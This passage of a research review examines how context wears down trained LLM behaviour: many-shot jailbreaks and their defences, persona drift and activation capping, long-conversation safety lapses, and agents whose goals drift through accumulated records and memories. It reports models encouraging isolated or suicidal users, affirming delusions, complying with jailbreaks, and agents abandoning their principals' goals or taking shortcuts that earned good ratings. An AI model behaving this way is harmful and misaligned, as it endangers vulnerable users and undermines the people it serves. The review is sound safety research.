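Differences in the variety and length of the training prompts may explain why the two studies disagree. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their result to variety, since their prompts presented the bad examples in more than one layout. They say that without this variety, the training did not generalise beyond its own data. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, so their model had to extend what it had learned to longer series. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and never tested on more than 48, so their model did not have to handle a longer series than those in its training.

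The fourth set is a reason for caution because its slope became shallower but did not disappear. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the retrained model would begin to give harmful answers at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens, which they treated as four times the length the model could read. However, Kim and colleagues ran models of the same family on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a user could supply that many examples. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledged that the curves might turn down again beyond the range they tested, and suggested that training on longer prompts might then help.

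Two of their side experiments bear on how such training works. They tried using activation steering to make the model treat the examples as somebody else's words, but every version was either too weak to help or so strong that it also damaged ordinary learning from context. This fits the suspicion that harmful and harmless learning share mechanisms, although fine-tuning evidently separated them somehow.

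In the other experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the bad answers within the user's text. This flattened the curves very well. Bayes' rule may explain this result. A model that expects to find such answers in a user's message, whatever the assistant is like, learns nothing about the assistant by reading them. The researchers did not pursue the method because they thought the model might also be learning to behave badly.

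### Text that defends

Context can also protect trained behaviour. Anil and colleagues put a warning before and after a prompt with 205 examples, telling the model that someone might be trying to trick it. The rate of harmful answers fell from 61% to 2%. The model could evidently still refuse after 205 examples, which is a further reason to doubt that long contexts had simply broken it. The researchers did not measure whether the warning also made the model refuse reasonable requests.

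A second defence placed 20 examples of refusals before the harmful ones, but this lowered the rate only from 61% to 54%. If all examples counted equally, 20 refusals would cancel about 20 of the 205 harmful examples, so the small effect is unsurprising. It is harder to explain this way why the warning worked, because a few sentences outweighed 205 examples. An explicit statement about what the examples are for may change how the model interprets all of them.

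*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a defence that adds one fixed example of safe behaviour just before the model replies. Without the defence, harmful answers generally became more common as the number of bad examples grew, but its protection did not weaken as the series became longer. It also caused the model to refuse few additional innocent requests. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 32 bad examples, the safe example worked better at the end than at the beginning or in the middle.

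A law that only adds up examples cannot explain this. Under such a law, one safe example would delay the crossover by about one bad example wherever it stood, and the delay would matter less as the series grew. Models appear to give special weight to the last thing they read, or to treat it as an instruction. The operator of a chat service can easily add the safe example after everything the user has written. An agent reads new material after every step, so its operator would have to keep putting the safe example back at the end.

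The defence leaves the model's weights alone, so it does not show that anyone has trained a model to learn more slowly from bad examples. Some newer models may respond differently to a long series of examples. In Liu and colleagues' only run with up to 64 reckless examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer misaligned replies after 64 than after eight. If that result is typical, the intercept and exponent are not enough to describe the curve, because a power law can level off but cannot reverse direction.

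## Do ordinary long conversations move a model away from its trained character?

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its trained assistant persona over the course of a conversation. Some users try to break a model's training on purpose, for example by filling a prompt with 200 examples of bad behaviour. But most people who talk to a chatbot for hours want help with something like a program, an essay or a difficult week. If persona drift happens in these ordinary conversations, trained behaviour can fail without an attack.

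### Drift from a prompted instruction

Early work measured how long models follow an instruction in the prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues gave two copies of a chatbot different system instructions, such as to reply only in French, and let them talk for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. In a test of 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B chat gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other chatbot's.

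Li and colleagues attributed the drift to declining attention to the system instructions. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on those instructions held steady while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This shows only that attention and instruction-following decline together. Raising the share did make the 70B model follow its instructions better, as did repeating the instructions during the conversation, but both methods somewhat reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test. Li and colleagues first called the effect persona drift and later renamed it instruction drift, which is a better name because instructed behaviours such as speaking French were never part of the model's trained character.

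### An axis for the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift from the trained persona in three models with downloadable weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They first had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. For each role, they wrote five system instructions and asked 240 questions under each, such as how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged how fully each of the 1,200 answers played the role. The researchers then averaged the network's internal activity over the answers that did so, and did the same for answers the model gave as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

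v = average activity as the normal assistant − average activity across the fully played roles

Persona vectors come from a similar subtraction for a single trait. Lu and colleagues located a model on the axis during a conversation by measuring how far its activity extended in the direction of v. A high value means the activity resembles the normal assistant's.

When the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, they found a similar one in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the normal assistant very close to the latter end. When the researchers pushed the models' activity away from the assistant end, the models claimed human names and life histories more often. Pushing it towards that end made the models better at resisting persona-based jailbreaks.

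A similar axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers gave the Gemma base model answers written by its post-trained version, the main directions separating the roles were nearly identical in the two models. They also pushed base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the assistant end of the axis. The models then completed sentences such as "My job is to" with more descriptions of therapists and consultants and fewer of religious callings.

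This supports the view that post-training builds the assistant from characters the model learned in pretraining. However, the base model was given another model's answers in the first test, so that result shows only that it could tell the characters apart, not that it would play any of them by default.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations in which Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the human user. Each of the three held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with every tested model in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. The tested models had no system instructions.

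In coding conversations, the tested models stayed close to their normal assistant activity. Writing conversations were mostly stable too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models finished much further from the assistant end of the axis, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted furthest in philosophy. The axis has no natural unit, so the differences between kinds of conversation are more informative than the raw distances.

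The researchers also grouped the user messages by meaning and compared the groups that came before the highest and lowest positions:

| Messages that kept the model near the assistant end | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own processes |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
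| Requests to edit and refine text | Requests for a distinctive authorial voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |

The meaning of a user's message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. This suggests that the latest message largely determines the model's position, rather than pushing the model a little further from wherever it already was. Much of the drift may therefore come from users' messages becoming more personal or stranger as a conversation goes on. Lu and colleagues point out that earlier turns still have an indirect influence, because they shape what the user writes next.

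These conversations were not entirely ordinary. The instructions to the simulated users stated their purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior", and one user played a media artist who treated chats as collaborative world-building. The coding users had the same instructions and caused little drift, so the instructions alone can't explain the result. But the experiment cannot show how often real users cause drift, and Lu and colleagues say a study with human participants would help.

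### When drift leads to harm

A model can move along the axis and still behave well. For example, a good reply to a grieving user should sound less like a consultant's report than a good reply to a question about a spreadsheet.

To test whether distance from the assistant end predicts harm, Lu and colleagues wrote 2,750 opening turns that gave a model a role and asked it a harmless question. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, and those further away gave them more often. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depended on the role. A model's position on the axis can show that it has left its usual character, but not which character it has adopted. For example, angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant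 end, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

Explicit role instructions had moved the models in this experiment, so it is weak evidence about the danger of gradual drift. For evidence of that danger, Lu and colleagues rely on a few conversations in which a person or another model imitated a vulnerable user. Qwen at first gave cautious answers about its own consciousness, but later reassured a user whose family was worried, saying the user was not losing touch with reality. In another conversation, it encouraged a distressed user's isolation. Llama responded to an allusion to suicide with encouragement. These cases show that serious failures can develop without a jailbreak, but a few chosen examples are not enough to estimate how common such failures are.

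### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to limit drift while a model runs, which they call activation capping. Despite its name, it sets a minimum. Let h be the network's activity at one layer, v the axis scaled to a length of 1, p the position of h along v, and τ the lowest position allowed. The method replaces h with:

h − v × min(p − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If p is 8, the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If p is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the method adds 2v, which brings the position up to 5. It leaves activity in all other directions unchanged.

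In the best setting, the researchers applied this at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ near the average position of normal assistant replies, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary.

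Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave between a quarter and just over a third of attempts successful. The researchers also chose the setting after trying many combinations on the same tests, so the result would probably be worse on new ones. None of the capability tests covered fiction or role play, the legitimate uses that capping seems most likely to harm.

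The 60% figure is about deliberate jailbreaks. To test capping on drift, Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with vulnerable users, with the users' messages unchanged. The capped models were more measured about AI consciousness and encouraged isolated users to contact other people. This is promising, but the users had written their messages in reply to the original answers, and might have responded differently to the capped models.

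### How loose is the tether?

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. The drift supports this conclusion because it appeared in models from three developers and with three different simulated users.

There is also evidence that training pulls models back toward their assistant character. In one case, a jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker who helped with insider trading. After the user had asked for enough explanations and practical advice, Qwen's internal activity returned to the normal assistant range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the attempts.

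Half is still a poor rate, given that the three models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when Lu and colleagues asked harmful questions without a jailbreak. The earlier conversation therefore seems to have still had some influence on Qwen even after the model's position on the axis looked normal. This is one case with one request, but it suggests that a developer who monitored only the axis could miss some of the effect of context.

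The conclusion also applies only to the training these models received. None was a frontier model, and none reasoned before answering, since the researchers had switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Better training might attach a model more firmly to its persona, so the result does not show a general limit on training.

### What OpenAI has reported about ChatGPT

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

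The statement appeared in August 2025, following news of a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after extensive interactions with ChatGPT (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a court had brought several mental health cases together in a single proceeding in California. The facts of such cases are for the courts to decide. OpenAI's admission is stronger evidence about the models than the lawsuits, because the company can study real conversations and had little to gain by reporting a weakness. But OpenAI gave no failure rate and did not explain the cause.

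OpenAI has since changed its models and how it uses them. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models trained with deliberative alignment, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently.

OpenAI published its first figure for long conversations in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on a test built from realistic scenarios selected because models were especially likely to fail on them. The failure rate on this test therefore does not represent the rate in normal use. Even a low rate would matter, because many people may be at risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that share held for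 the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described training models to notice when earlier messages make a later request more dangerous. In long test conversations, safe responses increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

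These results all come from the company's own tests, which outsiders cannot easily check. If the results are accurate, they support the view that training also governs how a model responds to context. After this training, signs of distress early in a long conversation should make the model more careful later.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level during a conversation. If it kept growing with every turn, a long enough conversation would defeat any training. They used GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for a model that keeps to its goal. They gave it and a test model the same conversation and, at each turn, measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

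In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone while a user pushed increasingly hard for informality. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. The tests used two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a small Qwen 2 model. Over the eight turns of the rewriting task and a similar number in the customer task, divergence went up and down without growing steadily. Reminding the simulated customers of their goals lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

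To estimate the stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence, D, from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + bD

The change is zero when D equals −a/b, which is about 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B (a = 29.2, b = −1.43). Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a restoring force that pulls a model back after it drifts.

However, b would be negative even without such a force. Suppose that divergence varies at random around a fixed level and that no turn affects the next. A lower value will then usually follow an unusually high one, and the fitted b will be about −1. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them, so its divergence at one turn barely predicted its divergence at the next. Lu and colleagues similarly found that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. The Llama result is evidence against rapid accumulation,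 but there were too few turns to rule out slow growth.

The evidence on reminders is also less consistent than the paper suggests. In the fitted equations, reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7.

More importantly, neither task measured trained character. The prompts told the model to play a customer or write three bullet points, and Dongre and colleagues treat drift from such instructions as different from a departure from intended values. GPT-4.1 also read the same conversation as the test model, so the measurements would not have shown any change that affected both equally. A stable level is not necessarily safe either. In the conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen stayed far from the assistant end while it kept supporting the user's delusions.

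### Character, accommodation or fading instructions

Drift has at least three possible explanations. In the persona explanation, a model that has just written several mystical replies becomes more likely to continue as a mystic. In accommodation, the model gives the current user what they seem to want, a habit that training on human ratings can encourage. In fading, early instructions lose influence as more text follows them.

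Fading is most plausible when the behaviour comes from a prompt. It fits the decline in attention that Li and colleagues measured, and it explains why repeating an instruction helps. It does not explain the drift that Lu and colleagues found, because their models had no system instructions that could fade and stayed in character through coding conversations with the same limit of 15 turns. It also cannot fully explain the results of Li and colleagues, because a chatbot whose instruction had merely faded should have returned to its default manner, but theirs began to follow the other speaker's instruction. Length alone is also unlikely to cause drift within 15 turns, since the models that Kim and colleagues tested with a neutral instruction mostly kept refusing until the context was nearly full.

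Accommodation fits the simulated conversations better. The latest message predicted the model's position well, and practical questions brought Qwen back towards the assistant. In the conversation about consciousness, Qwen became less cautious as the user rejected its cautious answers, and Lu and colleagues describe the result as sycophantic. A model that accommodates its user this way would be least reliable with someone who firmly believes something false.

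If the persona view is right, earlier turns should matter even when the latest message stays the same. The experiment with 2,750 openings supports this, because the role a model played while answering a harmless question affected how it answered a harmful one. Qwen's incomplete recovery after the jailbreak also supports it. But in both cases explicit instructions had assigned the role, and Liu and colleagues found that Gemini's own earlier replies had little influence by themselves.

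OpenAI's example of the suicide hotline could fit any of the three explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could keep the final message of a harmful conversation and change what comes before it. If the model replied just as badly with no history, the message alone would be the cause. If the model gave the bad reply after a coding conversation of the same length, but not after an empty history, length would be the likely cause. Researchers could also keep all the user's messages but replace the model's earlier replies with more careful ones. If that restored good behaviour, the model's own replies had been partly shaping how it behaved, and correcting an early mistake could prevent a much worse one later.

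## Do texts, notes and memories that an agent accumulates change its values?

An agent that works on one project for weeks accumulates documents, notes to itself and a record of its actions. If this text changes the agent's priorities, it may behave differently a month after passing its safety tests, even if nobody tried to influence it.

The text an agent accumulates can change its behaviour without changing its values. For example, an agent that reads a company's handbook will start filing reports in a different folder, as the company wants. If the agent's values had changed, it would show different priorities in situations the text did not cover, or be willing to do something it used to refuse.

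### Opinions before and after reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured belief shift, a change in a model's stated position or choice of action between the start and end of a stretch of context. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again. To state a position, the model chose between two opposing statements or gave a rating from 0 to 100. To test its actions, they described a situation and asked what it would do, or gave it simulated tools to use. Another model then judged which position its choice implied.

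Two of the tasks were overt attempts to change the model's views. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety questions. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a single technique, such as giving facts or invoking respected people.

The other two tasks had no persuasive aim. In one, a model read and summarised up to 80,000 words by a political writer such as Roger Scruton or Karl Marx. In the other, it researched the same work on the web and wrote a report. The questions before and after covered 51 political issues, including gun control and rent freezes. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed:

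| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Research probably had less effect than reading because the research agents collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. The amount of text also mattered during persuasion. Stated positions moved mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew. GPT-5 eventually changed 43.3% of its actions. A tester who stopped after a few rounds and asked only for the model's opinion would have missed much of the change in its actions.

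Grok 4 read 80,000 words of conservative philosophy in its context. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, begins by mistakenly saying that the model was "trained" on them, but later says correctly that the drift involved no change to its parameters. The 27.2% figure for changed positions is an average over fourteen works. Grok changed about 34% of its positions after reading the seven conservative works and 20% after the seven progressive ones.

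### How much of this was a change of mind?

Models answer with some randomness, so a few positions would change if a researcher asked the same question twice. Geng and colleagues report no control for this. They tested whether the proportion of changed answers was above zero, but random changes alone would put it above zero.

The research task can serve as a rough substitute. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's political answers changed after research, so chance alone cannot be reversing them often. By the same reasoning, chance probably accounts for no more than about 11 of the 27 points for Grok. Reading also moved models' stated positions towards the politics of the text, which is further evidence of a real effect.

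Other parts of the results look more like noise. Gemini changed about a quarter of its actions both after reading a whole book and after a brief search, although the book should have influenced it more. After reading progressive works, Grok reversed 14% to 28% of its choices between two statements, but its ratings moved by about one point or less on average. It may have been almost undecided on those questions, or its ratings may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. After it read Scruton's *Conservatism*, by contrast, its ratings moved by 54 points.

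The moral and safety questions have no similar comparison. GPT-OSS-120B changed between 22.8% and 24.4% of its positions in the debates and under all five persuasion techniques. This narrow range suggests that some of its answers would have changed no matter what the other model argued.

The choice of questions also raised the figures. The researchers selected safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and dilemmas on which the models took opposite sides. They had asked for dilemmas with no obviously correct answer. One of the safety requests was for a guide to giving public officials small gifts under an imaginary law that permits them, which a sensible model might accept or refuse. The results therefore provide little evidence about the dispositions that developers most want to protect, such as refusing to help with a poisoning.

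A model is sometimes right to change its position. One that never yielded to a good argument would be a poor adviser, and some of the refusals that models gave up may have been mistaken. To test whether a model responds to the quality of arguments, researchers could give it sound and unsound arguments for the same conclusion. A reasonable model would change its position much more in response to the sound ones. Researchers could also present both sides and vary which came last, to check whether the model simply agrees with the most recent argument.

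The reading results are harder to defend as good reasoning. The 51 issues included a ban on TikTok and insurance cover for fertility treatment, which a general work of political philosophy is unlikely to discuss. If such a book changes a model's answers on half of these issues, the model is probably adopting the writer's outlook, as we would expect if context selects characters.

Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a text's outlook from that of its information by hiding the sentences most closely related to each of ten issues. With the ten closest sentences hidden, Grok still changed 86.7% of its answers after reading conservative works, compared with 90% after reading the full text. They concluded that the broader framing was responsible. However, ten relevant sentences alone changed 76.7% of answers, and fifty changed 90%, as many as the full text. Framing can't be the whole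 explanation if a short extract has nearly the same effect as a book. A simpler explanation is that the slant is present throughout the text, so almost any substantial part of it can change the answers.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, documents full of reckless advice had almost no effect on Gemini's own advice. A model's positions on contested politics, where developers do not train it towards one answer, may be easier to change than its rule against harming users. If so, reading could change a model's opinions while leaving its main safety training intact.

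### Agents that lose sight of a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated investment fund to test whether an agent will keep working for the person who gave it a task, which an opinion poll does not show. The system prompt told the agent to manage the fund's shares for a single goal, such as maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The agent then traded for 30 simulated quarters while emails and news articles favoured a competing goal, which always required different shares. For example, a stakeholder might write that higher profits would help struggling pension funds. No message directly told the agent to change its goal.

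The researchers defined goal drift as the fall in the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right stocks:

drift = share in the right stocks without pressure − share in the right stocks with pressure

The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If an agent invested 80% correctly in a run without pressure and 60% in a run with it, its drift was 0.2. When agents were simply told their goal, those that had to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and those that had to cut emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Telling them to pursue only that goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

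These goals came from a prompt, not from training, so the experiment does not directly test whether context can override trained values. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which are qualities that developers train into models. An agent that abandons profit to reduce pollution may therefore be following its training rather than its instructions.

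In a second experiment, the prompt told the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. All the models drifted more after a longer first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least, and only slightly after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were also more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy new ones, so some of the drift came from failing to undo earlier decisions.

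To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own past replies with random strings. Agents with more of these strings in their context drifted more, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. But an agent that copies random strings cannot trade, and the scoring counts this as maximum drift. The result, which Arike and colleagues call only suggestive, is therefore evidence of copying but much weaker evidence that copying changes an agent's goals.

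### Continuing earlier mistakes

If agents copy the pattern of earlier actions, a mistake in the record could lead to further mistakes. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this on newer models in the same simulation. Their score uses the shares an agent holds at the time, so an agent can recover:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

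A fully invested agent with 60% of its money in the right stocks has a drift of 0.4, the fraction in the wrong ones.

Under the usual pressure, every newer model showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then gave the models a 30-quarter record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them take over for the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

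In a longer version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones. This is weak evidence of a change of values. An employee who inherits a badly arranged portfolio and forgets to fix it may have good aims, even though the client still ends up with the wrong investments.

An agent's own record might influence it more than somebody else's, since models sometimes recognise and prefer their own writing. To test a model on its own past, Menon and colleagues had it maximise profit for 15 quarters, then replaced the system prompt with instructions to lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched to lowering emissions, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

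So some models do continue a course found in their own earlier actions, even against their current instructions. The experiment does not show that authorship matters, because the researchers did not give the models an identical record under another model's name. Silently rewriting the instructions was also a strange change. It left the agent with a history that made no sense under the new prompt, and the agent might reasonably have treated the mismatch as a possible error.

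Some developers train models to rank sources of instructions, but following that ranking did not reliably predict how well a model resisted an inherited record of past actions. Qwen followed the system prompt over a contradictory user more often than Gemini or Claude did, but it was worse at recovering from such a record. A model can respect the ranking and still copy past actions, because those actions aren't instructions from anyone.

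The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. When they took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, all except Qwen recovered well, possibly because managing the queue required simpler decisions than trading stocks. Many people would prefer an agent that abandoned this goal, so loyalty to a goal is not the same as good values.

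### How saved notes feed back into behaviour

In these simulations, the record disappears when the run ends, but an agent with memory can carry it into later tasks. The agent acts, receives feedback and saves a note about what worked. On a similar task, the system retrieves the note into the context, which makes the same action more likely. If the action appears to succeed again, the agent saves another note.

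This loop could make a rare behaviour common. Suppose an agent takes an improper shortcut on 1% of tasks. Each time it does, a satisfied user rewards it, and the agent saves a note that adds 2 nats to the log-odds of taking the shortcut on every later task.

| Notes saved | Log-odds of the shortcut | Probability on each task | Average number of tasks until the next note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% | 100 |
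| 1 | −2.6 | 7% | 14 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 36% | 3 |
| 3 | +1.4 | 80% | 1 |

The agent writes its first note after 100 tasks on average, and the next two after only 17 more. Without memory, its shortcut rate would have stayed at 1%. A developer who tested the new agent on 50 tasks would have about a 60% chance of seeing no shortcuts.

These figures are invented, and several things can slow or stop a real loop. A complaint could produce a note that warns against the shortcut, the system might not retrieve the old notes, or the agent might ignore them. An ideal Bayesian learner would also count each piece of evidence only once. It would learn from the user's rating but not from rereading its own account of the decision, just as it would learn nothing from coin flips it had made up. The danger arises when an agent treats its accumulating notes as independent evidence.

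### Agents that learn from their own experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how saved experience affects an agent's safety. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of ordinary programming problems for three rounds and save a summary of its strategies to memory. They then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the memory and 54.4% with it. Successful harmful answers rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the memory, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

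This is a large loss from notes about normal work, but the cause is unclear. The notes could have taught the agent to value finishing a job above everything else. They might also have made a harmful request look like one more programming exercise, or weakened refusals simply by lengthening the prompt, as harmless text did in some of Kim and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the strategies with unrelated text of the same length would have helped separate these explanations.

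In another experiment, Shao and colleagues studied shortcuts in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, using 40 test cases with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one case, an agent whose memory associated reassurance with high ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across the seven models, agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of runs, but never did so without the memory. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the result shows how agents use misleading memories, not how often they create them.

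The researchers ran a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This matches the loop in the calculation above, where one lucky success starts a rapid change. This was one illustrative run with ten test questions, so it can't show how common such collapses are.

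Telling the agents in the prompt that memories were for reference only and that they had to decide for themselves helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of bad decisions in the other test fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The agents could evidently give their memories less weight when told to, but the instruction did not restore their original behaviour.

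Agents can save programs as well as notes. Shao and colleagues also had agents write small programs for one task and reuse them in a similar, more sensitive one. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe conduct, either because the program had a security hole or because the agent used it carelessly. Most of this is poor workmanship and is weak evidence about the agent's values, but it spreads the same way as problems in notes, because the agent trusts its earlier work and does not check it again.

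### Agents that edit their own description

*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a text file called SOUL.md sets out an agent's personality, values and limits, and a second file, MEMORY.md, automatically records each exchange. People can read and edit both. The design also includes a check that asks the agent a fixed set of questions, compares a compressed form of its answers with the original, and reports drift if the difference exceeds a threshold. This check can detect that the agent has changed, but somebody still has to decide whether the change is for the worse.

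Restoring an agent's original description may not restore its behaviour if its memories, which are stored separately, stay in place. *Layered Mutability* (2026) tested this in a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini. The original description called for careful reasoning that acknowledges uncertainty. The experimenter edited it and let the agent build up memories while users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence. When the experimenter restored the original description but kept the memories, the agent did not return to its earlier behaviour. It still showed more of the trait it had acquired, and its answers matched the original description much less well than they had at the start.

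Anyone who inspected only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal. But the memories also recorded what the users liked, so the agent may have been following those preferences rather than keeping a new character. A test with new users who had asked for caution could have shown which explanation was right.

An agent can also rewrite the profile that describes its values. *MicroVerse* (2026) measures this in a simulated world. Each agent has a fixed profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a copy that it can edit. The agent scores its memories from 1 to 10 for importance. When the scores of new memories reach a set total, it reads both profiles and some of its most important memories, then decides whether to revise the copy. The simulation records the copy at regular intervals as well as after each revision, so the data include agents that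 never revise theirs.

This arrangement creates a more direct feedback loop than ordinary notes do. The agent's current values help determine what it does and which events it considers important, and it then uses those events as reasons to revise its values. Keeping the original profile in view gives the agent something to return to, though it can still decide that the original was wrong.

### Deployment as a second period of value formation

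Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that effects like these will become hard to avoid as agents improve. His first premise is that companies will want agents that learn on the job. A person who could not form new memories would struggle in most office jobs, however well educated, because even data entry involves errors and exceptions that people learn to recognise. An agent that has worked out a difficult problem should also not have to repeat the reasoning every time.

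The second premise is that new beliefs can change how an agent applies its values. A child who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian without caring more about animals than before. An agent trained to help people and avoid harming them might conclude that some AI systems count as people and save that conclusion. Its trained values would be the same, but they would lead it to act quite differently. Deployment would in effect become a second period in which the agent's values form, and the developer controls that period less closely than training.

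Herd thinks it would be difficult to guard against value changes by letting agents learn only facts and skills, because these are hard to separate from values. For example, an agent could easily generalize from a useful fact like "this customer lies about deliveries" to "customers lie". He also suggests that an agent that reflects on its conclusions might gradually make its values more consistent, which could be good or bad.

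Herd's argument explains how memory could change an agent's values, but it doesn't establish how often this will happen. His evidence from existing systems is mainly reports he had not checked, in which chatbots claimed to be self-aware and groups of models made radical statements. He proposed testing the idea in simple text-based worlds. The experiments with saved notes are a start, but most measured refusals or shortcuts. None followed an agent that drew a general moral conclusion from experience and then applied it to an unrelated matter.

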